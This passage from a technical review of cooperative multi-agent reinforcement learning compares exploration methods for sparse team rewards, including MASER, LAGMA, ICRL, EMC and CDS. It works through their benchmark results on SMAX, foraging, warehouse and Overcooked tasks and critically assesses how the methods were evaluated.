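With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent's own value and the team's value count equally. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward that rises as its observation gets closer to the subgoal. MASER measures closeness in a learned representation, where two observations are close if the available actions have similar values in both.

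LAGMA, Na and Moon's method, has the team follow whole paths. It sorts states into a small number of groups, 256 in the sparse-reward tests, and records the average return $C$ that followed each group. It also stores the sequences of groups with the highest returns. When the team moves into a new group on one of these reference paths, it receives the bonus

$$\gamma \max\Big(C(s') - \max_{\mathbf a'} Q(s',\mathbf a'),\; 0\Big),$$

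which corrects the learned value if it is lower than the recorded return.

Both methods need some reward before they can guide the team. Until then, MASER's values reflect little more than the networks' random starting weights, so its subgoals are arbitrary, and LAGMA's recorded returns are all 0, so they don't favor any path. The StarCraft tests in both papers avoided this difficulty by using the semi-sparse rewards described at the start, which give 200 points for a win, add 10 for each enemy killed and subtract 5 for each unit lost.

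### Independent Contrastive RL

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues at Princeton, 2025) introduces Independent Contrastive RL (ICRL), a method that needs no reward. The designer instead supplies a single goal $g^*$ for the team to reach and a function that computes the team's current goal state from all the agents' observations. For combat, the function adds up the enemies' health, and $g^*$ is 0.

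ICRL trains two encoders, which are networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers. One encoder, $\phi$, takes an agent's observation and action, and the other, $\psi$, takes a team goal. The critic is the negative distance between their outputs:

$$f(o_i,a_i,g) = -\lVert \phi(o_i,a_i) - \psi(g) \rVert_2$$

The encoders learn to make this distance small when the goal tends to follow the action. For each training example, ICRL draws one agent's observation and action from the replay buffer, along with the goal state that the whole team reached some steps later. The delay is random and averages 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$, if the episode lasts long enough. With a batch of $K$ such pairs, numbered by $j$ and $k$, the contrastive loss is

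$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K} \left[\log \frac{e^{f(o_j,a_j,g_j)}}{\sum_k e^{f(o_j,a_j,g_k)}} + \log \frac{e^{f(o_j,a_j,g_j)}}{\sum_k e^{f(o_k,a_k,g_j)}}\right]$$

plus a small term that keeps the values in check. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right goal for an action from all the goals in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right action for a goal. If a batch has two pairs, and every correct match has a distance of 1 and every wrong one a distance of 3, each probability is 0.88. If all distances are equal, it is 0.5.

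After successful training, $f$ is higher for actions that make the team more likely to reach $g$, and earlier arrivals count for more. It therefore ranks actions in the same order as a Q-function would if the team were rewarded for being at the goal.

All agents share one policy network, $\pi(a_i \mid o_i, g)$, which learns to choose actions with a high $f$. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode in pursuit of $g^*$, each acting on its own observations.
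2. ICRL stores the episode in the replay buffer.
3. It draws actions and later goal states from the buffer and updates the encoders.
4. It updates the policy for goals that the team has actually reached.

The policy thus learns to reach many goals, but the team collects experience only while pursuing one, $g^*$. This reduces the relabelling problem described above, because the partners were pursuing $g^*$ in every stored episode. The critic's estimate for $g^*$ therefore reflects how they behaved with that goal, though their policies may have changed since.

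In tasks with a fixed list of actions, giving the critic the policy's probabilities for all the actions, instead of just the chosen action, proved essential. When Nimonkar and colleagues gave the critic only the chosen action on one combat map, the team never won.

### Results in combat

Nimonkar and colleagues tested ICRL in SMAX, the fast substitute for StarCraft combat, with five seeds per method. The other methods received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The table shows each method's highest average win rate during training, which lasted 50 million steps for ICRL.

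| Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines on each side | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 marines on each side | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |

MAPPO's mean of 36% has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, as it would if two runs reached 90% and three stayed at zero. Using each method's highest win rate also favors unstable methods. The estimated probability that ICRL beats MAPPO on a randomly chosen SMAX map is 94% by highest win rate and 86% by final win rate.

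CMAE and QMIX never won the battle of three stalkers against five zealots when only victory earned a reward. Those results come from StarCraft itself, however, and SMAX's scripted enemies may behave differently.

The comparison with MASER and LAGMA covers only the map with two stalkers and three zealots on each side. ICRL won 60% of battles there by 5 million steps, while MASER's win rate never exceeded 1% and LAGMA never won. The appendix reports slower progress for ICRL on the same map, with 33% at 5 million steps and 82% at 8 million. The gap is large either way, but MASER and LAGMA ran without the rewards for kills that their own tests included.

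ICRL's lead was smaller on maps with random starting positions and unit types. MAPPO ended with a higher win rate for teams of five, but ICRL did better for teams of ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness made the rival agents explore more widely. It may also have produced some easy battles, which would work like a curriculum.

On the map with stalkers and zealots, the agents' behaviour changed well before they won regularly. At first they fled to the edge of the map and died there. Then they learned to stand still and shoot at approaching enemies. By 4 million steps they were concentrating their fire and "kiting", which means retreating between shots so that close-range enemies can't catch up. By 8 million steps, stalkers and zealots had taken on different roles, although they shared one network. IPPO's agents still acted almost at random.

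Nimonkar and colleagues write that the agents tried several strategies in the first 2 million steps without winning once. However, their appendix lists an average win rate of 8% at both 1 million and 2 million steps, so agents in at least some runs had won by then.

### A robot with one agent per leg

ICRL also worked on a simulated four-legged "ant" robot in which a separate agent controlled each leg's two joints. The robot had to walk to a random point up to 10 metres away and stay within half a metre of it. It spent 271 of 1,000 steps at the target with ICRL, 235 with a single contrastive learner controlling all the legs, and 7 with IPPO.

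The difference between 271 and 235 is about one standard deviation, but the robot with a separate agent for each leg also learned sooner. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that this is because each agent searches only over its own leg's movements. Dividing control between agents made no difference to the final result on a two-legged running robot, and a simulated humanoid rarely reached its target with any method.

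### How much the choice of goal gives away

The main combat comparison gives ICRL more information than its rivals get. Suppose the enemies start with a total health of 100, and a losing team reduces it to 60. MAPPO receives a reward of 0, as it would if the team had done no damage. ICRL stores an example of how to reach 60. Because its goal encoder takes health as a number, ICRL can learn which actions lead to lower totals and extend that pattern towards 0. StarCraft's dense reward contains similar information, because it increases with damage. A fairer test would also give MAPPO the enemies' total health, for instance through potential-based hints that rise as it falls.

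Nimonkar and colleagues tested whether the designer has to single out enemy health. They used the agents' full observations as the goal, taking an arbitrary stored state and setting every enemy's health to 0. On the map with stalkers and zealots, ICRL did even better with this goal than with the original one. But the full observations still include enemy health, so the learner could observe partial progress.

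Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) found in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* that full-state goals can hinder single robots learning from stored data when success depends on only a few variables. Their remedy lets the user specify which variables count.

In another test, MAPPO explored more through noisy actions, noisy network weights or a reward for keeping the policy random, yet it still never won on the same map. This rules out simple noise as a substitute for ICRL, but it doesn't show how MAPPO would do with information about enemy health.

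The most informative test compared ICRL with four other learners that used the same goal and the same kind of relabelling. The table gives win rates on the same map:

| Learner | 4 million steps | 5 million steps | 8 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRL | 18% | 33% | 82% |
| Imitation of relabelled episodes | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| One network instead of two encoders | 5% | 12.5% | 31% |
| One network, trained with TD updates | 1% | 5% | 16% |
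| Hindsight experience replay | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the four alternatives won some battles within 8 million steps, but MAPPO never won on this map. Relabelled information about enemy health therefore probably explains part of ICRL's advantage over MAPPO, but it can't explain the whole advantage, because ICRL won more than twice as often as any other learner with the same information.

Imitation was ahead at 4 million steps but improved little after that. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes a weakness that may explain this. Imitation treats every relabelled episode as a success at reaching some goal, and never uses the failure to reach the original goal as evidence against the actions taken.

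### Why pursuing one distant goal leads to exploration

ICRL has no novelty bonus, so it is surprising that its agents explore at all. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) reports the same behaviour in the single-agent method that ICRL builds on. On three robot-arm tasks, random play had no success in 75 million steps. An agent that always pursued the final goal had its first success after about 3,200 to 15,900 attempts, depending on the task. Before that, it had learned to move its hand, then push objects, then pick them up.

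Pursuing only the hard goal worked better than practising on a mixture of easy and hard goals. As in the team experiments, replacing the two encoders with one network made the method much less effective.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The policy steers the agent toward states whose representations resemble the goal's. At the start, all representations are nearly identical, so every state resembles the goal. Contrastive training then separates the representations of visited states from one another. The component they share with the goal doesn't help separate them, so training removes it, and visited states come to resemble the goal less. Unvisited states keep their resemblance, so the agent heads for them next. After the first success, the representations of states on the successful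 path become more similar to the goal's, so the agent returns to those states.

Bastankhah and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions that include a fixed representation of the goal, that visited states lose their resemblance to the goal. They tested the explanation on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three positions. Frequently visited states looked less like the goal before the first success and more like it afterwards. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples when the researchers replaced the learned representations with a separate number for each pair of states.

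The theory doesn't guarantee fast exploration, since in the worst case the agent has to rule out every state. When Liu, Tang and Eysenbach set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored.

Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism operates in teams, but the theory covers only single agents. If they are right, the combat goal also steers exploration toward progress. A losing team has already seen high totals of enemy health, so the totals it hasn't seen are mostly lower, and reaching them means weakening the enemy.

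### Tasks that a goal can't describe

ICRL requires a task with an end state the designer can describe, such as a delivered crate. Keeping a warehouse running all day has no such state. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are hard to express as goals. For other games in the JaxMARL library, they suggest goals such as a certain number of finished soups or the highest possible payoff.

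Using the payoff as the goal can recreate the original problem. If a team has never earned anything, every attempt has reached the same payoff, 0, so relabelling can't show which attempts came closer to success. The goal has to include something that changes on the way to success, such as the crate's position.

Goals described in words could cover more tasks. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabelling to robot policies that follow written instructions. When the robot fails at a task, the method relabels the attempt with a task it did accomplish and trains on that, so that what the robot learns can help with the original task. This work involves single robots rather than teams.

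A goal also leaves out penalties. In the climbing game, suppose the goal is the outcome with a reward of 11. With a random partner, action a reaches it one time in three, while b and c never do, so an agent correctly prefers a. It avoids relative overgeneralisation only because it ignores the penalty of −30. If that penalty stands for a broken crate, the team may break many crates while it learns. A designer can make an undamaged crate part of the goal, but because a goal is either reached or missed, the designer can't use it to specify how much damage is acceptable for a faster delivery.

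## What comparisons on common tasks show

Like most researchers who introduce a method, Nimonkar and colleagues chose the tasks and competing methods for their own tests. Benchmark studies run many existing methods on the same tasks, so they can show whether a remedy that outperforms others in its original paper also does so elsewhere. Two of these studies include tasks with sparse team rewards.

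### The 2020 benchmark

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine standard algorithms, none with an exploration bonus, on 25 cooperative tasks. They tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and then trained it with five seeds on all the tasks there. The Multi-Robot Warehouse, where each delivery earns 1, had the rarest rewards:

| Warehouse | MAPPO | IPPO | MAA2C | COMA | IQL | VDN | QMIX |
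|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 21.2 | 20.2 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 49.4 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Small, 4 robots | 27.0 | 19.8 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition methods, here VDN and QMIX, need fairly dense rewards to learn each agent's part of the team value. But IQL, which has no team value to divide, also failed, as did COMA. All four methods learn values for actions, whereas MAPPO, IPPO and MAA2C need only a value for each situation.

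The off-policy methods, including QMIX, also trained for only a tenth as many steps as the on-policy ones. The comparison is fair only if replay makes up for the difference, but a team can't replay successes it hasn't had.

The same study also tested games in which success is easy to find but risky. In the climbing game, MAPPO, IPPO and MAA2C earned 7 per round in every run instead of the available 11. In a second game, two matching choices earned 10, a safe choice earned 2, and a mismatch carried a penalty of between 25 and 100. All nine algorithms earned only the safe 2 at every penalty level in that range, but 10 when there was no penalty. Standard algorithms therefore don't overcome relative overgeneralisation even in a game with nine joint actions.

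### Eleven algorithms in 2025

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested eleven algorithms, four of which have special ways of exploring. EMC rewards errors in predicting the agents' action values, and MASER chooses subgoals with high estimated values. EOI rewards each agent for behavior that distinguishes it from its partners. CDS also rewards agents for being different, but it makes them share their most useful experience.

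All the algorithms trained for the same number of steps on a given task, for instance 10 million in foraging and 40 million in the warehouse. Papadopoulos and colleagues used five seeds. They took the settings for the newer methods from the original papers and used their software's defaults for the four standard ones (MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA and QMIX).

The next table lists each exploration method after the learner it extends. In the foraging tasks, no agent could load an item alone, and a score of 1 means the team collected all the food. The warehouse tasks use the "hard" setting, which has half the usual number of requests.

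| Task | MAA2C | EOI | QPLEX | CDS | EMC | QMIX | MASER | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents, 8×8 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, 9×9 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, 11×11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 2 agents, 12×12 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
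| Foraging, 5 agents, 20×20 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Foraging, 8 agents, 25×25 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30×30 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 2.3 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 6.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
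| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 |

On the 20×20 foraging grid, plain MAA2C scored 0.78, while EMC and MASER scored 0.01. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, CDS scored 27.4 and MAPPO 17.1, but EMC and MASER made no deliveries. Two algorithms not in the table were also tested on that warehouse task. HAPPO scored 24.1, and MAT-DEC, which uses a transformer network, scored 27.9.

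In foraging, none of the four exploration methods scored more than 0.01 above the learner it extends. In the warehouse, CDS beat QPLEX on all three tasks, and EOI beat MAA2C on two. A likely reason is that warehouse robots can deliver shelves alone and benefit from spreading out, whereas foragers have to gather at the same item. Papadopoulos and colleagues also suggest that EOI's emphasis on individuality can hinder close cooperation.

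In Overcooked, agents earned rewards only for delivering soups, at 20 points each. In the smallest kitchen, MAA2C scored 287 and MAPPO and EOI each scored 280, or about 14 soups per episode, while EMC and MASER scored 0. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks must carry things between opposite corners, every method stayed near zero even after 100 million steps. The best average was 0.13, or about one soup every 150 episodes.

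### Why value-based bonuses failed

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the poor results of EMC and MASER to their reliance on action values. A team that has rarely received a reward has no useful value estimates, so bonuses and subgoals based on them send the agents in irrelevant directions. This also follows from the formulas of both methods, described earlier.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite the 12×12 grid with two agents, where success is less rare, as a case where the values helped. EMC scored 0.87 there, but plain QPLEX scored 0.98, so the result shows that EMC can handle such a task but not that its bonus helps.

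MASER had the best score in the four-agent version of Pressure Plate, where agents must stand on plates to open doors for one another. It scored −88, compared with −136 for MAPPO. Papadopoulos and colleagues list this task as sparse, but their appendix describes a reward at every step based on each agent's distance from its plate. The result therefore shows that MASER can work when there are frequent rewards to train its value estimates. With six agents, MASER's score fell to −5,257, compared with −494 for MAPPO.

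Empty value estimates explain why a bonus doesn't help, but not necessarily why agents do worse with it. Son, Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026). A bonus added to the task reward can outweigh it, and one agent's exploration can look like failure to the others, which then abandon a joint plan that was working.

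Their method, EFXplorer, keeps the two rewards separate. Each update is determined by the smaller of two values: the action's advantage for the task and the agent's exploration surplus, which is its expected novelty reward minus a target called a budget. Novelty therefore can't make up for a loss on the task. EFXplorer beat strong competing methods in SMAX, particle worlds and a set of simulated robot tasks, but Son and colleagues did not test it on foraging or the warehouse. The budget rises only after an episode earns more than a reference level, so it can't rise while every episode earns 0, which makes the method better suited to protecting a success than to finding the first one.

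### The cost of exploration

EMC took an average of 19 days to train on each warehouse task, while MAPPO took 12 hours. Part of this gap arises because Papadopoulos and colleagues ran MAPPO on ten copies of the environment at once and EMC on only one. QPLEX, which EMC extends, also used one copy and took 2 days and 17 hours, about a seventh of EMC's time. CDS, which also extends QPLEX and did improve on it, took just over 3 days.

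### How far to trust the scores

Papadopoulos and colleagues did little tuning for their 2025 benchmark. They justified this with preliminary tests that showed no significant differences, but the settings for EMC and MASER came from work on StarCraft. EMC, MASER, QMIX and CDS all lowered their random exploration from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, which is 1,000 foraging episodes but only 100 of the 80,000 warehouse episodes. A team that had not succeeded by then had little chance of succeeding later.

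QPLEX explored four times as long as EMC and CDS, which makes the comparison less fair. But the exploration schedule can't explain all the differences in score, because QMIX had the same schedule as MASER and still scored 0.94 on the smallest foraging grid. MASER's listed batch size is 1, compared with 32 for QMIX.

Five seeds are also a small sample. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues in which comparing average scores over five runs per Atari game made a useless change look beneficial more than half the time. In *CRAX* (2026), a single-agent benchmark, uncertainty fell from about 40% with three seeds to 22% with five, and three seeds were too few to rank the methods.

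Some averages in the 2025 benchmark combine very different runs. MAT-DEC's score in the two-robot warehouse is 6.00 ± 8.49. If the second number is a standard deviation, one run at 18 and two at 0 would produce this result, although the paper reports five seeds and calls the range a 75% confidence interval. The order of CDS, MAT-DEC and HAPPO in the four-robot warehouse is therefore uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.01 in foraging, because the gap is large and consistent across the bigger grids.

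Papadopoulos and colleagues scored each run by its best policy near the end of training. This favours unstable methods, because one good test is enough and later collapses don't count. It also makes the zero scores of EMC and MASER more convincing, since even their best policies received no reward.

A return of zero doesn't show why the agents failed. In foraging, they might never find the food, or they might all find it but try to load it at different times. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) propose measuring such events directly, for instance by counting failed loading attempts in foraging and blocked moves in the warehouse. They found that policies with nearly the same return can coordinate very differently.

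### What "sparse" means in StarCraft

Papers use "sparse" for several different rewards, so MASER's poor benchmark results don't necessarily contradict its success in "sparse" StarCraft battles. The next table shows what a team would earn if it lost all five of its units, depending on how many of the five enemies it killed first.

| Reward rule | No damage done | Three enemies killed |
|---|---|---|
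| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | −1 | −1 |
| 1 for a win, 0 otherwise | 0 | 0 |
| +200 for a win, +10 per enemy killed, −5 per unit lost | −25 | +5 |
| Damage and kills added up and paid at the end | 0 | more than 30 before rescaling |

The first rule is the official sparse option in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* and Nimonkar and colleagues use the second. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the third sparse, and the MASER paper also used it. The fourth comes from *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation*.

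The third rule rewards every kill, so MASER had useful value estimates long before its first victory. When Nimonkar and colleagues rewarded only victories, MASER almost never won, which is consistent with the foraging and warehouse results.

The choice of reward rule also affects which method ranks best. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) names FoX as the strongest earlier method for battles with few immediate rewards, but HMASD for "super sparse" ones. The same paper copied its CMAE scores from CMAE's original paper, because the released code worked only for two agents and didn't include StarCraft. Copied scores are risky even when the task has the same name. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) found that results for the same StarCraft battles differed widely between papers, even after it limited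 the comparison to 2 million training steps.

That review also found that most papers tested on only a few of the 39 StarCraft battles in use. *How much can change in a year?* (2023) warns that such selections give misleading averages and that battles below the top difficulty level have become trivial. *SMACv2* (2022) found too little randomness in the original battles and introduced a version with random unit types and starting positions. Methods that had done well on the original battles struggled to win in the new version.

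Offline learning, where teams train on stored data, has a similar problem. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) compared a simple independent learner with the published scores of five other methods on seven StarCraft datasets. The simple learner had the highest average on five of the seven datasets.

Newer work often uses the same environments. In *Causality-Aware Efficient Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Cao, Yang and colleagues introduced a method that ignores state variables with little estimated effect on the reward and encourages exploration by the agents whose actions affect the reward most. It won an average of 55.9% of battles across 12 SMACv2 settings, compared with 50.9% for the next-best method. But they tested it only in StarCraft and football, and did not compare it with EMC, MASER or CDS.

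### Later tests on the same sparse tasks

*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) repeated part of the benchmark with six seeds. EMC and MASER failed again in the warehouse and on every foraging task except the 12×12 grid with two agents. The paper shares authors with the 2025 benchmark, so the repeat isn't an independent check.

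Its own method, SMPE², shows that an exploration bonus can work on these tasks. It extends MAA2C, the benchmark's strongest algorithm on foraging tasks. Each agent learns to use its own observation to infer the useful parts of what its partners see. A hash function sorts these inferences into bins, and the agent earns a count bonus for reaching bins it has seldom visited. Unlike the signals in EMC and MASER, this bonus does not come from action values, so it can guide the agents before they have earned any reward from the task.

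SMPE² fully solved the foraging tasks with three agents on the 9×9 and 11×11 grids, which Papadopoulos and colleagues had listed as open challenges. In the SMPE² paper's ablation tests, the method failed completely without the bonus, and counting the agents' raw observations instead of their inferences worked less well. The failures of EMC and MASER are therefore evidence against bonuses built on uninformative values, not against novelty bonuses in general.

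The 2020 conclusion about value decomposition has only partly held up. Papadopoulos and colleagues reject it because QPLEX learned to deliver shelves in the warehouse and QMIX nearly solved the smallest foraging grid. But their QMIX teams delivered almost nothing in the warehouse, even after ten times as many training steps as in 2020.

*MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for two robots in the tiny warehouse. QMIX scored 3.25 after 20 to 30 million steps, while basic IPPO scored 0.13 after 20 million and an improved version scored 0.38 after 5 million. But Papoudakis and colleagues' IPPO scored 20.2 after 40 million steps, so the new ranking is probably due more to weak settings or short training for IPPO than to a strength of QMIX. The default settings produced no learning in 2 million steps, which shows how much these scores can depend on tuning.

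### Remedies the benchmark leaves out

The 2025 benchmark does not test reward shaping. Its Overcooked software can give extra rewards for intermediate steps, but Papadopoulos and colleagues switched them off. According to *CooT* (2025), earlier work on Overcooked usually adds such rewards and phases them out during training.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that, without hints, plain PPO could not learn in 1 million steps to play a kitchen that forces the cooks to cooperate, so its experiments added hints at half strength. The near-zero scores in Coordination Ring therefore show only how algorithms perform without hints from a designer, which might change the scores considerably.

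For foraging, *LLM-ALSO* (2026) provides the missing comparison between teams trained on the sparse reward alone, with fixed hints, and with hints written by a language model. In each comparison, the teams use the same learning algorithm and are scored on the original sparse reward.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also added prioritised replay to their software for all off-policy methods, but they report no comparison of results with and without it. They did not test curricula either, although foraging would suit one because a team could start on a small grid, where plain MAA2C already collects nearly all the food, and move to larger grids as it improves.
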